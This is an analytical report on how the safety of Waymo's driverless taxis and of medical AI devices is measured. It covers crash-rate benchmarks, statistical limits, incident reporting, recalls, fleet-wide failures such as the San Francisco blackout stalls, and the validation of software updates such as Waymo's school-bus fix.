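The second death was also in Tempe, in September 2025. Waymo told the regulator that its car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), the rider fell into the road, and another car hit him and drove off. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and threw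 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. The crashes still belong in the count because the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

Two of the three crashes happened before the end of June 2026, a rate of about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

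Based on RAND's figure of 1.09, Waymo would be expected to have had three fatal crashes, so two would not be unusual. The IIHS figure is a better match because it covers the same urban areas, excluding freeways, and counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo's rates do. RAND's figure counts people killed on all American roads.

Each death also raises the number of miles needed. The upper limit is 3/n only for a clean record. With one death it is 4.74/n, with two 6.30/n and with three 7.75/n:

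| Fatal crashes so far | Miles to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it offers a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with the Waymo software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that people make, but human crashes can't include a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

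### What is the human benchmark?

A human benchmark is a fraction, with vehicles in police-reported crashes on top and miles driven underneath. Researchers can reasonably disagree about both numbers.

A crash rate can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and the two differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so the comparable human rate is the one for crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo look about 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

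The largest dispute is about unreported crashes. The federal regulator estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage to the police. Waymo therefore raises its benchmark for injury crashes by dividing the reported number by 0.68. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its own cars. IIHS adjusted the Waymo count instead, removing crashes that a person would not have reported.

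Waymo also adjusts for location. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so it gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its taxis drive most. The published injury rates allow a rough check of how much each adjustment matters:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

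In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as IIHS's after the correction. Location probably explains most of the remaining difference, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts that its taxis serve. The two sources also cover different years, and IIHS often had to match Californian crashes by place name because the coordinates were missing.

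Waymo's approach is right in principle, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. With the corrected IIHS benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 64% lower. Waymo's rate is well below the benchmark in either comparison, but its published totals for injuries prevented are much less certain than they appear.

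Other differences are harder to correct for:

- **Road type:** Both comparisons leave freeways out of the human figures. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make the human benchmark too low. Waymo says it will report freeways separately once it has enough miles on them.
- **Speed and time of day:** In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If this reflects slower roads in general, it may favour Waymo on severity. On the other hand, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and neither benchmark allows for that.
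- **Empty cars:** Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy in empty Waymos too, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend this average as a measure of how people really drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". The average car is also older than Waymo's. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

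The average death rate for human drivers also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. A driverless car that is slightly safer than today's drivers might not be safer than drivers in 2040.

### Whose fault were the crashes?

Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which some people think is unfair to the company because other drivers cause most of its serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Where a Waymo did contribute, it had usually been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An earlier article, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, reached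 a similar conclusion about 45 crashes from mid-2025. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of their 64 cases.

But a crash rate based only on fault would need a human benchmark judged in the same way, and the police data don't provide one. The evidence about fault also comes mostly from the company's own descriptions. A car can also be hit more often than it should be without being legally at fault, for example if it brakes unexpectedly.

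Unexpected braking does not seem to have made rear-end collisions more common overall, though it may have caused some of them. IIHS found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference.

Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car. For example, if a Waymo stops suddenly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. Police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched, so this rule keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out harm that a driverless car could plausibly cause by driving hesitantly.

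All of these disputes are about Waymo because no other company publishes the figures they depend on. Operators must report crashes to the regulator but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, had 50 crashes that IIHS thought a human driver might have reported, compared with Waymo's 89. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can say which had the higher crash rate. Waymo's record therefore can't be used as evidence about driverless cars in general.

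### Do miles on old software count?

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. Suppose the current one has been in use for eight weeks. At four million miles a week, it has driven 32 million miles. If nobody has died, the upper limit on its death rate is 3/32 million, or about 9 per 100 million miles, roughly four times the IIHS figure for human drivers. A version would need eight months to drive the necessary 136 million miles without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

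Eight weeks of driving, or about 32 million miles, can be enough to show that a new version has fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes, and Waymo at its usual rate would have about 21. Human drivers would also have nearly seven crashes with a serious injury or a death. If the new version had none, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human benchmark of 0.21. The comparison has to rely on older software only for deaths.

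Waymo defends pooling its miles by arguing that dividing them into smaller portions would weaken the statistics. It also notes that recent driving makes up a larger share of the total than older driving. According to the published totals, the first half of 2026 accounts for more than a third of the 271 million miles, so the record is more recent than it may seem. Researchers also pool data for other safety technology. IIHS, for example, has combined data on automatic emergency brakes from several manufacturers to see whether they prevent crashes.

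That precedent supports a narrower claim than people usually want to make, because studies of emergency brakes measure only whether a type of technology has reduced crashes so far. Waymo's pooled figures are a good measure of the same thing for its taxi service. But a passenger who gets into a taxi today wants to know how safe the software in that car is. Waymo treats this as a separate question, which it answers with tests before each release.

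The figure pooled across software versions would barely change if a new version were worse. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its data up to December 2025, and the same reduction in its data for March and June 2026. If the next version had twice the usual injury rate for eight weeks, it would have about 43 injury crashes instead of 21, but the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%.

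The best argument for carrying evidence over is that past releases have not made Waymo's record worse. Its rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The published totals also make it possible to isolate the first half of 2026 by subtraction. In the four cities that appear in both the December and June data, Waymo drove another 92 million miles and had roughly 57 injury crashes. That is about 0.6 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. The number of crashes with a serious injury or a death did not rise at all, although human drivers would have had about 18. (Police reports that arrive late could still add some.)

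This recent record is strong evidence even without the data from the 2022 software. It shows that Waymo's usual process produces good releases, which is a reason to expect the next one to be good. But a long run of good releases can't rule out a bad one, for the same reason that a clean driving record can't prove a death rate of zero. If Waymo had made 50 releases without a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still, by the formula, be as high as about one in 17 releases.

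An evaluator can also compromise and count old miles at a discount. Suppose the last 32 million of Waymo's miles up to June 2026 came from one version with no deaths, and the two known fatal crashes happened in the 239 million miles before that. At half weight, the older record counts as one fatal crash in about 120 million miles. The upper limit on the death rate then depends on the weight:

| Weight given to older miles | Upper limit on fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
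|---|---|
| None | 9.4 |
| A quarter | 4.3 |
| Half | 3.1 |
| Full | 2.3 |

No statistical rule determines how much weight to give miles driven before a software update, and the weight should depend on what the update changed. Nearly all of the old evidence still applies after a correction to the map of a car park, but little of the old evidence about pedestrians still applies after a new system for detecting them is introduced. Waymo's published files break down its miles by place and not by software release, so outsiders can compare calendar periods but can't choose a sensible weight for any particular update.

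### How soon would a doubling be noticed?

A new version could also be much worse than the previous one and still be safer than the average driver. To detect this, an evaluator could wait until the fleet has driven the distance in which the previous version would average nine crashes, and raise an alarm if there have been 15 or more. If the crash rate hasn't changed, this gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the fleet should have about 18 crashes, and the alarm goes off 79% of the time.

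At four million miles a week, the published rates give these waiting times:

| Kind of crash | Usual rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that a person might report to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 7 million | Under 2 weeks |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 13 million | Just over 3 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 31 million | 8 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 180 million | 10 months |
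| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 810 million | Nearly 4 years |

A CUSUM chart needs similar distances.

The company would therefore detect a doubling of injury crashes while the faulty version was still on the road, but it would almost certainly not detect a doubling of crashes that cause a serious injury or death in that time. A version with the usual rate of these severe crashes has a 70% chance of having none in eight weeks, and a version with twice that rate still has a 49% chance, so eight weeks without one gives the company almost no evidence about which version it has.

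The doubling would cause about nine additional crashes with a serious injury or a death over the 810 million miles needed to detect it. The worsened fleet would have 18 such crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have about 170. Someone who only wants driverless taxis to be safer than human drivers could accept the delay, but nine avoidable crashes are a good reason for the company and its regulator to look for earlier signs.

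Minor crashes are an obvious early sign, but the rates of minor and severe crashes don't necessarily rise together. For example, a fault that made the car brake too late for pedestrians on fast roads at night could kill someone without noticeably increasing the number of minor crashes.

These waiting times also assume that the whole fleet gets worse and that nothing else changes. Waymo's injury rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix, so moving cars from Phoenix to Los Angeles would raise the average even if the software stayed the same. An evaluator has to compare each city with its own past, which takes longer. In Austin, Waymo drove about 400,000 miles a week in the first half of 2026. If injury crashes doubled only there, the same test would take about ten months.

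Analysing the crashes also takes time. The IIHS results came out in July 2026 but covered driving only up to December 2024, because three researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand. They call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Less than two weeks of driving would be enough to detect a doubling of the crash rate on their measure, but with a similar delay, nobody would know about it for another year and a half.

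## How are rare severe failures found when the averages look good?

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Waymo, the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they did not affect its figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

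A crash rate can also hide a failure that has already hurt people. Suppose a fleet has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, one of them because the software fails to recognise a person lying in the road. An update cuts the other 66 crashes to 59 but makes this failure three times as common. The total falls by 7%, from 67 to 62, even though the cars run over three people instead of one. Even if the other crashes had stayed at 66, nobody would notice two extra in the total, because chance typically moves a count of 67 by about eight.

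To find a fault like this, someone has to look at individual cases, and the usual place to start is incident reports.

### What a crash report covers

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out which crashes companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A company has five days to report a crash on a public road if its driverless system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had any of these results:

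- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
- An airbag opened in any of the vehicles.
- Any of the vehicles needed a tow.

Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the driverless car hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

The order requires a company to report a crash without first deciding who was at fault, even if the company knows of the crash only from a newspaper or a lawsuit. It also covers crashes in which the driverless car touched nothing but allegedly contributed. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves these crashes out.

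But the order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to report a near miss with a child, a red light run at an empty junction or a car that blocks an ambulance. The construction closure would not have needed a report either. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to hear of them some other way.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. An outsider would need these details to see that several odd crashes had the same cause. The basic data have had errors too, because according to NHTSA, companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and vice versa.

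### The Cruise crash

A report can also omit the most important part of an incident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

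Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The California DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant the video to show regulators the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept them from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and the company's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention it. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, as well as a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA.

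From that first report, a regulator would have counted one injured pedestrian in a crash that another driver had started. The fault lay in what the car did next, and a full account of this one crash was enough to expose it. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million driverless miles, so the chance of such a crash by then was only 5% to 39%. By the zero-event bound, Cruise would have needed at least 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out even the higher rate.

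### Reports and recalls of medical AI

MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, depends much more on the reporter's judgement. A manufacturer must report when it has information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

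A self-driving car crash in which an airbag opens is reported whatever the cause, but a cancer that an AI missed is reported only if somebody connects the diagnosis, perhaps two years later, with the software that read the scan. If a radiologist notices and corrects the AI's mistake, there is usually no harm to report, although the next radiologist might not notice a similar mistake.

Even when a report arrives, it may not show whether the AI was at fault. An "AI device" can be a whole ultrasound machine, so a report may concern a cracked probe or an overheating battery. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 25% possibly involved the AI and that 35% gave too little information to tell.

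An investigator needs the original scan, the AI's output and the software version to tell whether an error came from the model or from the systems around it. Running the scan through the same version again is a useful first test. If the error comes back, the cause is probably the model or its threshold. If it doesn't, the scan may have arrived late or incomplete, or the screen may have shown the wrong patient's result. This test works less well for language models, which can give different answers to the same input.

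Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because a maker has usually acknowledged one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had recalls, 182 in total. The makers gave these causes:

| Cause | Recalls |
|---|---|
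| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

The physical and biochemical hazards probably had little to do with AI. The diagnostic errors could have come from the AI or from the hardware that supplied its data.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. That is plausible, since most of these devices reach the market without a prospective test on patients. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are recent, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year. About 97% of all the devices also had no recall in their first year.

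Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues mention investor pressure to launch quickly as a possible reason. Another is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people use their devices and notice faults. A device without recalls may be safe, or it may have few users. Its maker may also have fixed a fault in an ordinary software update, which the study doesn't count unless the maker called it a recall.

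### Warnings that come before harm

Near misses, hard braking, traffic violations and calls for remote help are much more common than serious crashes, so a change in them shows up sooner. If a fleet the size of Waymo's had one near miss with a pedestrian per 100,000 miles, a test would need 900,000 miles, or less than two days, to detect a doubling of that rate. The same test needs nearly four years to detect a doubling of crashes with a serious injury or death.

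Regulators have begun to collect such data. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Since July, police have been able to send a company a notice when they see one of its cars apparently break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

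Counts of events such as near crashes, hard braking and remote calls are useful only if they rise and fall with injuries, and there is little evidence that they do. The best evidence comes from human drivers. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed people driving around Washington, DC, in the early 2000s, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Drivers who had more near crashes also tended to have more crashes. But most of those crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths or serious injuries. Operators of driverless cars have published little that links their cars' hard braking or remote calls to later injuries.

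The connection between hard braking and injuries may also differ for driverless cars. An update that makes a car brake earlier for children could increase hard braking while preventing injuries. An update that makes the car miss more pedestrians could reduce hard braking, because the car doesn't brake or request help for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by calculating near misses from recorded positions and speeds. A car and a pedestrian crossing the same spot half a second apart would count as a near miss whether or not the car reacted. The pedestrian still has to appear in the recording, and someone may need to analyse it again with a better detector to find them.

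Some violations are clearly dangerous even without statistics. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, where children may be crossing, and have entered construction zones, where people work in closed lanes. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's reason for its ban: "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The DMV was right not to wait until a car hit a worker.

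A company can measure such incidents regularly with safety performance indicators, which it attaches to the claims in its safety case. For the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes, a sensible indicator is the share of closures that they enter. A rate per mile would be misleading because cars seldom meet closures. A construction crew would not accept one car in 500 driving into its site, but if a car meets a closure every 2,000 miles, that is only one entry per million miles.

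To predict how many injuries will follow when an indicator crosses its threshold, the company would also have to estimate how often a car that enters a closure would hit someone. As long as no one has been hurt, that estimate is based mostly on engineering judgement.

### Looking where errors are likely

Evaluators can also search ordinary cases for errors that nobody has reported. Suppose that one in 2,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe contains a harmful error, such as a wrong dose. If a hospital checks 200 random notes, the chance that it finds at least one is:

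1 − (1,999/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

For an 80% chance, it would have to check about 3,200 notes.

Enriched sampling means taking more cases from a group in which errors are concentrated. The hospital might use a trigger that selects notes about high-risk drugs, notes that doctors edited heavily, or notes on patients who came back within three days. If the trigger selects 5% of notes and these contain 80% of the errors, 100,000 notes divide up like this:

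| | Notes | Harmful errors | Error rate | Chance that 200 reviews find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| Selected by the trigger | 5,000 | 40 | 1 in 125 | 80% |
| Not selected | 95,000 | 10 | 1 in 9,500 | 2% |

The same 200 reviews are therefore about eight times as likely to find an error. Hospitals used triggers long before they had AI. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared methods of detecting harm on the same 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Voluntary reports had captured four cases of harm, while a review guided by triggers found 354.

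The trigger in the example misses ten errors, probably of kinds that nobody considered when choosing it. A trigger based on risky words, for instance, won't select a note that leaves out a drug allergy. The hospital should therefore also check some unselected notes at random. But even if it checked 200 and found no errors, the error rate among all unselected notes could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean more than 1,400 errors instead of ten.

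Errors are 16 times as common in the selected notes as in all notes, so the hospital should report results from the enriched and random samples separately, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend.

An AI judge can serve as the trigger, but a hospital shouldn't choose one by how often it agrees with clinicians. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge that misses all five unsafe notes in a set of 100 agrees with clinicians as often as one that catches all five but wrongly flags five safe notes.

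A driving company can search its logs in the same way. After the incident on Highway 101, Waymo could retrieve every recorded approach to a closed lane, including those where the car behaved correctly, and look for near misses. It can only do this for hazards that someone has already identified, and few people would have thought to search for cars that moved off after hitting a pedestrian.

### When many cars fail together

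Checking cars or trips one at a time can miss a failure that affects a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

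*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, so somebody had to fetch it in up to 64. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops.

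One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. In January, a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records contain only three such instances, but the city says its staff were too busy to write everything down.

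A crash rate captures none of this, because a car that stops in the road and hits nothing adds no crashes. A rate of stoppages per mile would not have revealed the danger either, because 64 retrievals over 100 million miles is fewer than one per million miles. If the retrievals were spread evenly over a year, the company would have to fetch a car about every six days, which it could easily do, but in San Francisco it had to fetch all 64 during one emergency.

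Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the stalling an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). A test of a single car would probably have gone well, because the remote staff would have answered at once.

Waymo has not disclosed how many cars each remote worker supports, but a made-up example shows how quickly waiting times can grow. Suppose 30 workers support 829 cars, and each request takes one minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, the workers get about 14 requests a minute and can handle 30, so the cars hardly wait. Then the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The workers can answer only 30 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 28 minutes (829/30). It spends six of those minutes driving, one getting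 help and about 21 waiting. With half as many cars, the wait would be about seven minutes, so doubling the fleet without adding staff would roughly triple the wait.

The stalled robotaxis can also block each other, as some did in San Francisco, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

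To find this kind of weakness in advance, a company has to test its cars, remote staff and hotline together under a sudden load. Useful measures include the largest number of cars stopped at once, the longest blockage and the slowest answer to an emergency call. In its filing, the SFMTA asks the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises with city agencies. It also describes a warning from June 2025, six months before the power cut, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor. California's new rules require operators to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. When officials close an area in an emergency, operators must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

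Groups of Waymo's cars have since blocked traffic for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. In November, several got stuck on flooded streets in the city, and Waymo paused its service there, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Power cuts, flat batteries and floods have little in common, so a company that prepares only for its most recent emergency will probably not be ready for a different kind.

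A fault in medical AI can also affect many hospitals at once, because they run copies of the same software. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered about 935,000 units, an average of more than 8,500 per recall. Each hospital might see only one or two odd results and dismiss them.

San Francisco still lacks much of the information it needs to prepare for another power cut. Waymo gave state regulators detailed data on the stoppages but claimed confidentiality, so the city could not see where the cars had stopped or for how long. At a public hearing in March, the company again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. It also would not give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

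## How is it shown that a fix or an update has worked?

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. The update caused a fault in a feature that nobody had changed, which is meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for the recall that followed.

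A fix is also an update, so it can do the same kind of damage. Its developer has to show that the old fault is gone and that the new version still handles everything the old one handled well. Much of the earlier evidence still applies after a small change, but the school bus fault shows why developers can't test only the part they edited. (In the United States, makers of medical AI can agree some of these tests with the FDA beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan.)

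### From replay to rollback

The quickest test is a replay, in which engineers run the new version on recordings of the failure. A hospital can run a missed scan through an updated tool within minutes. With a car, the recording is no longer reliable once the new version drives differently from the old one. If a car should have stayed stopped for a school bus but drove on, a replay can still show whether the new version would have moved. But if the car should have changed lanes before a freeway closure, engineers need a simulator to estimate how drivers in the next lane would have reacted.

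A new version can also pass a replay even if it handles only the recorded cases correctly. Engineers therefore vary those cases, for example by moving the bus to the far side of the road or adding a second vehicle behind the car.

Regression tests cover cases that the old version got right. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a bleed detector on the same 1,000 scans, all of which show a bleed:

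| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 885 | 15 |
| Old version missed it | 35 | 65 |

The old version missed the bleed on 10% of the 1,000 scans, and the new version missed it on 8%. Because both versions read the same scans, the comparison depends only on the 50 where they disagree. The new version was right on 35 of those and wrong on 15, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than one time in 100. If each version had read a different set of 1,000 scans, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 10% and 8% about one time in eight. The update is probably an improvement, but a radiologist should still look at the 15 bleeds that only the new version missed. If they are all small bleeds near the skull, the hospital may not want the update.

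Regression tests cover only situations that someone thought to include. Waymo's August release presumably passed the company's tests, so the tests probably contained no school bus encounter that triggered the fault.

In shadow mode, the new version runs on live cases while the old version or a person stays in charge. This tests it on current patients, scanners and roads, which old recordings may lack. In medicine, it also keeps the new version's predictions from affecting the labels used to score them, because clinicians don't act on those predictions. In driving, shadow mode shows what the new version would do at each moment but not what would happen next, because the new version doesn't control the car.

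The developer can then release the new version in stages. Suppose Waymo gives it to a random 5% of its cars for a week. At the fleet's pace of four million miles a week, those cars would drive about 200,000 miles. The other 95%, driving in the same cities and weather, would provide a comparison. A fault that appears every 2,000 miles would show up about 100 times, but one that appears once in a million miles would have only an 18% chance of showing up.

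A staged release is much safer if the developer can also roll back to the previous version. Rollback requires keeping that version in working order and deciding in advance which results would trigger it. Sometimes no earlier version is suitable. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns freeway construction zones, Waymo dates the affected systems back to March 2022. The company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a new version. Rolling back Mia, the breast-screening AI in Grampian, would not have helped either, because the change was in the mammography machines.

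### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's general standard as avoiding unreasonable risk. Waymo considers whether its cars avoid crashes, complete trips without a driver and obey traffic rules. After release, it checks whether the cars still meet the measures it used to approve them. Waymo's 2025 guidelines apply this approach to each new software release, and the company assesses the release's remaining risk before approving it.

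*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests in detail. Waymo simulates situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to react urgently. It then compares the software's collisions and serious injuries with those of a simulated human driver who is sober and watching the hazard.

These collision tests would probably not have revealed the school bus fault, because a stopped bus does nothing surprising, but a test of whether the cars obey traffic rules could have. The standard also leaves a lot to judgement, since "unreasonable risk" has no fixed numerical threshold. Waymo doesn't publish test results for each release, so outsiders know that a release passed but not by how much.

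### Waymo and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of only one incident but thought others were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

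Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to the same day. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it describes as successful.

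Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company took no cars off the road, because all of them already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

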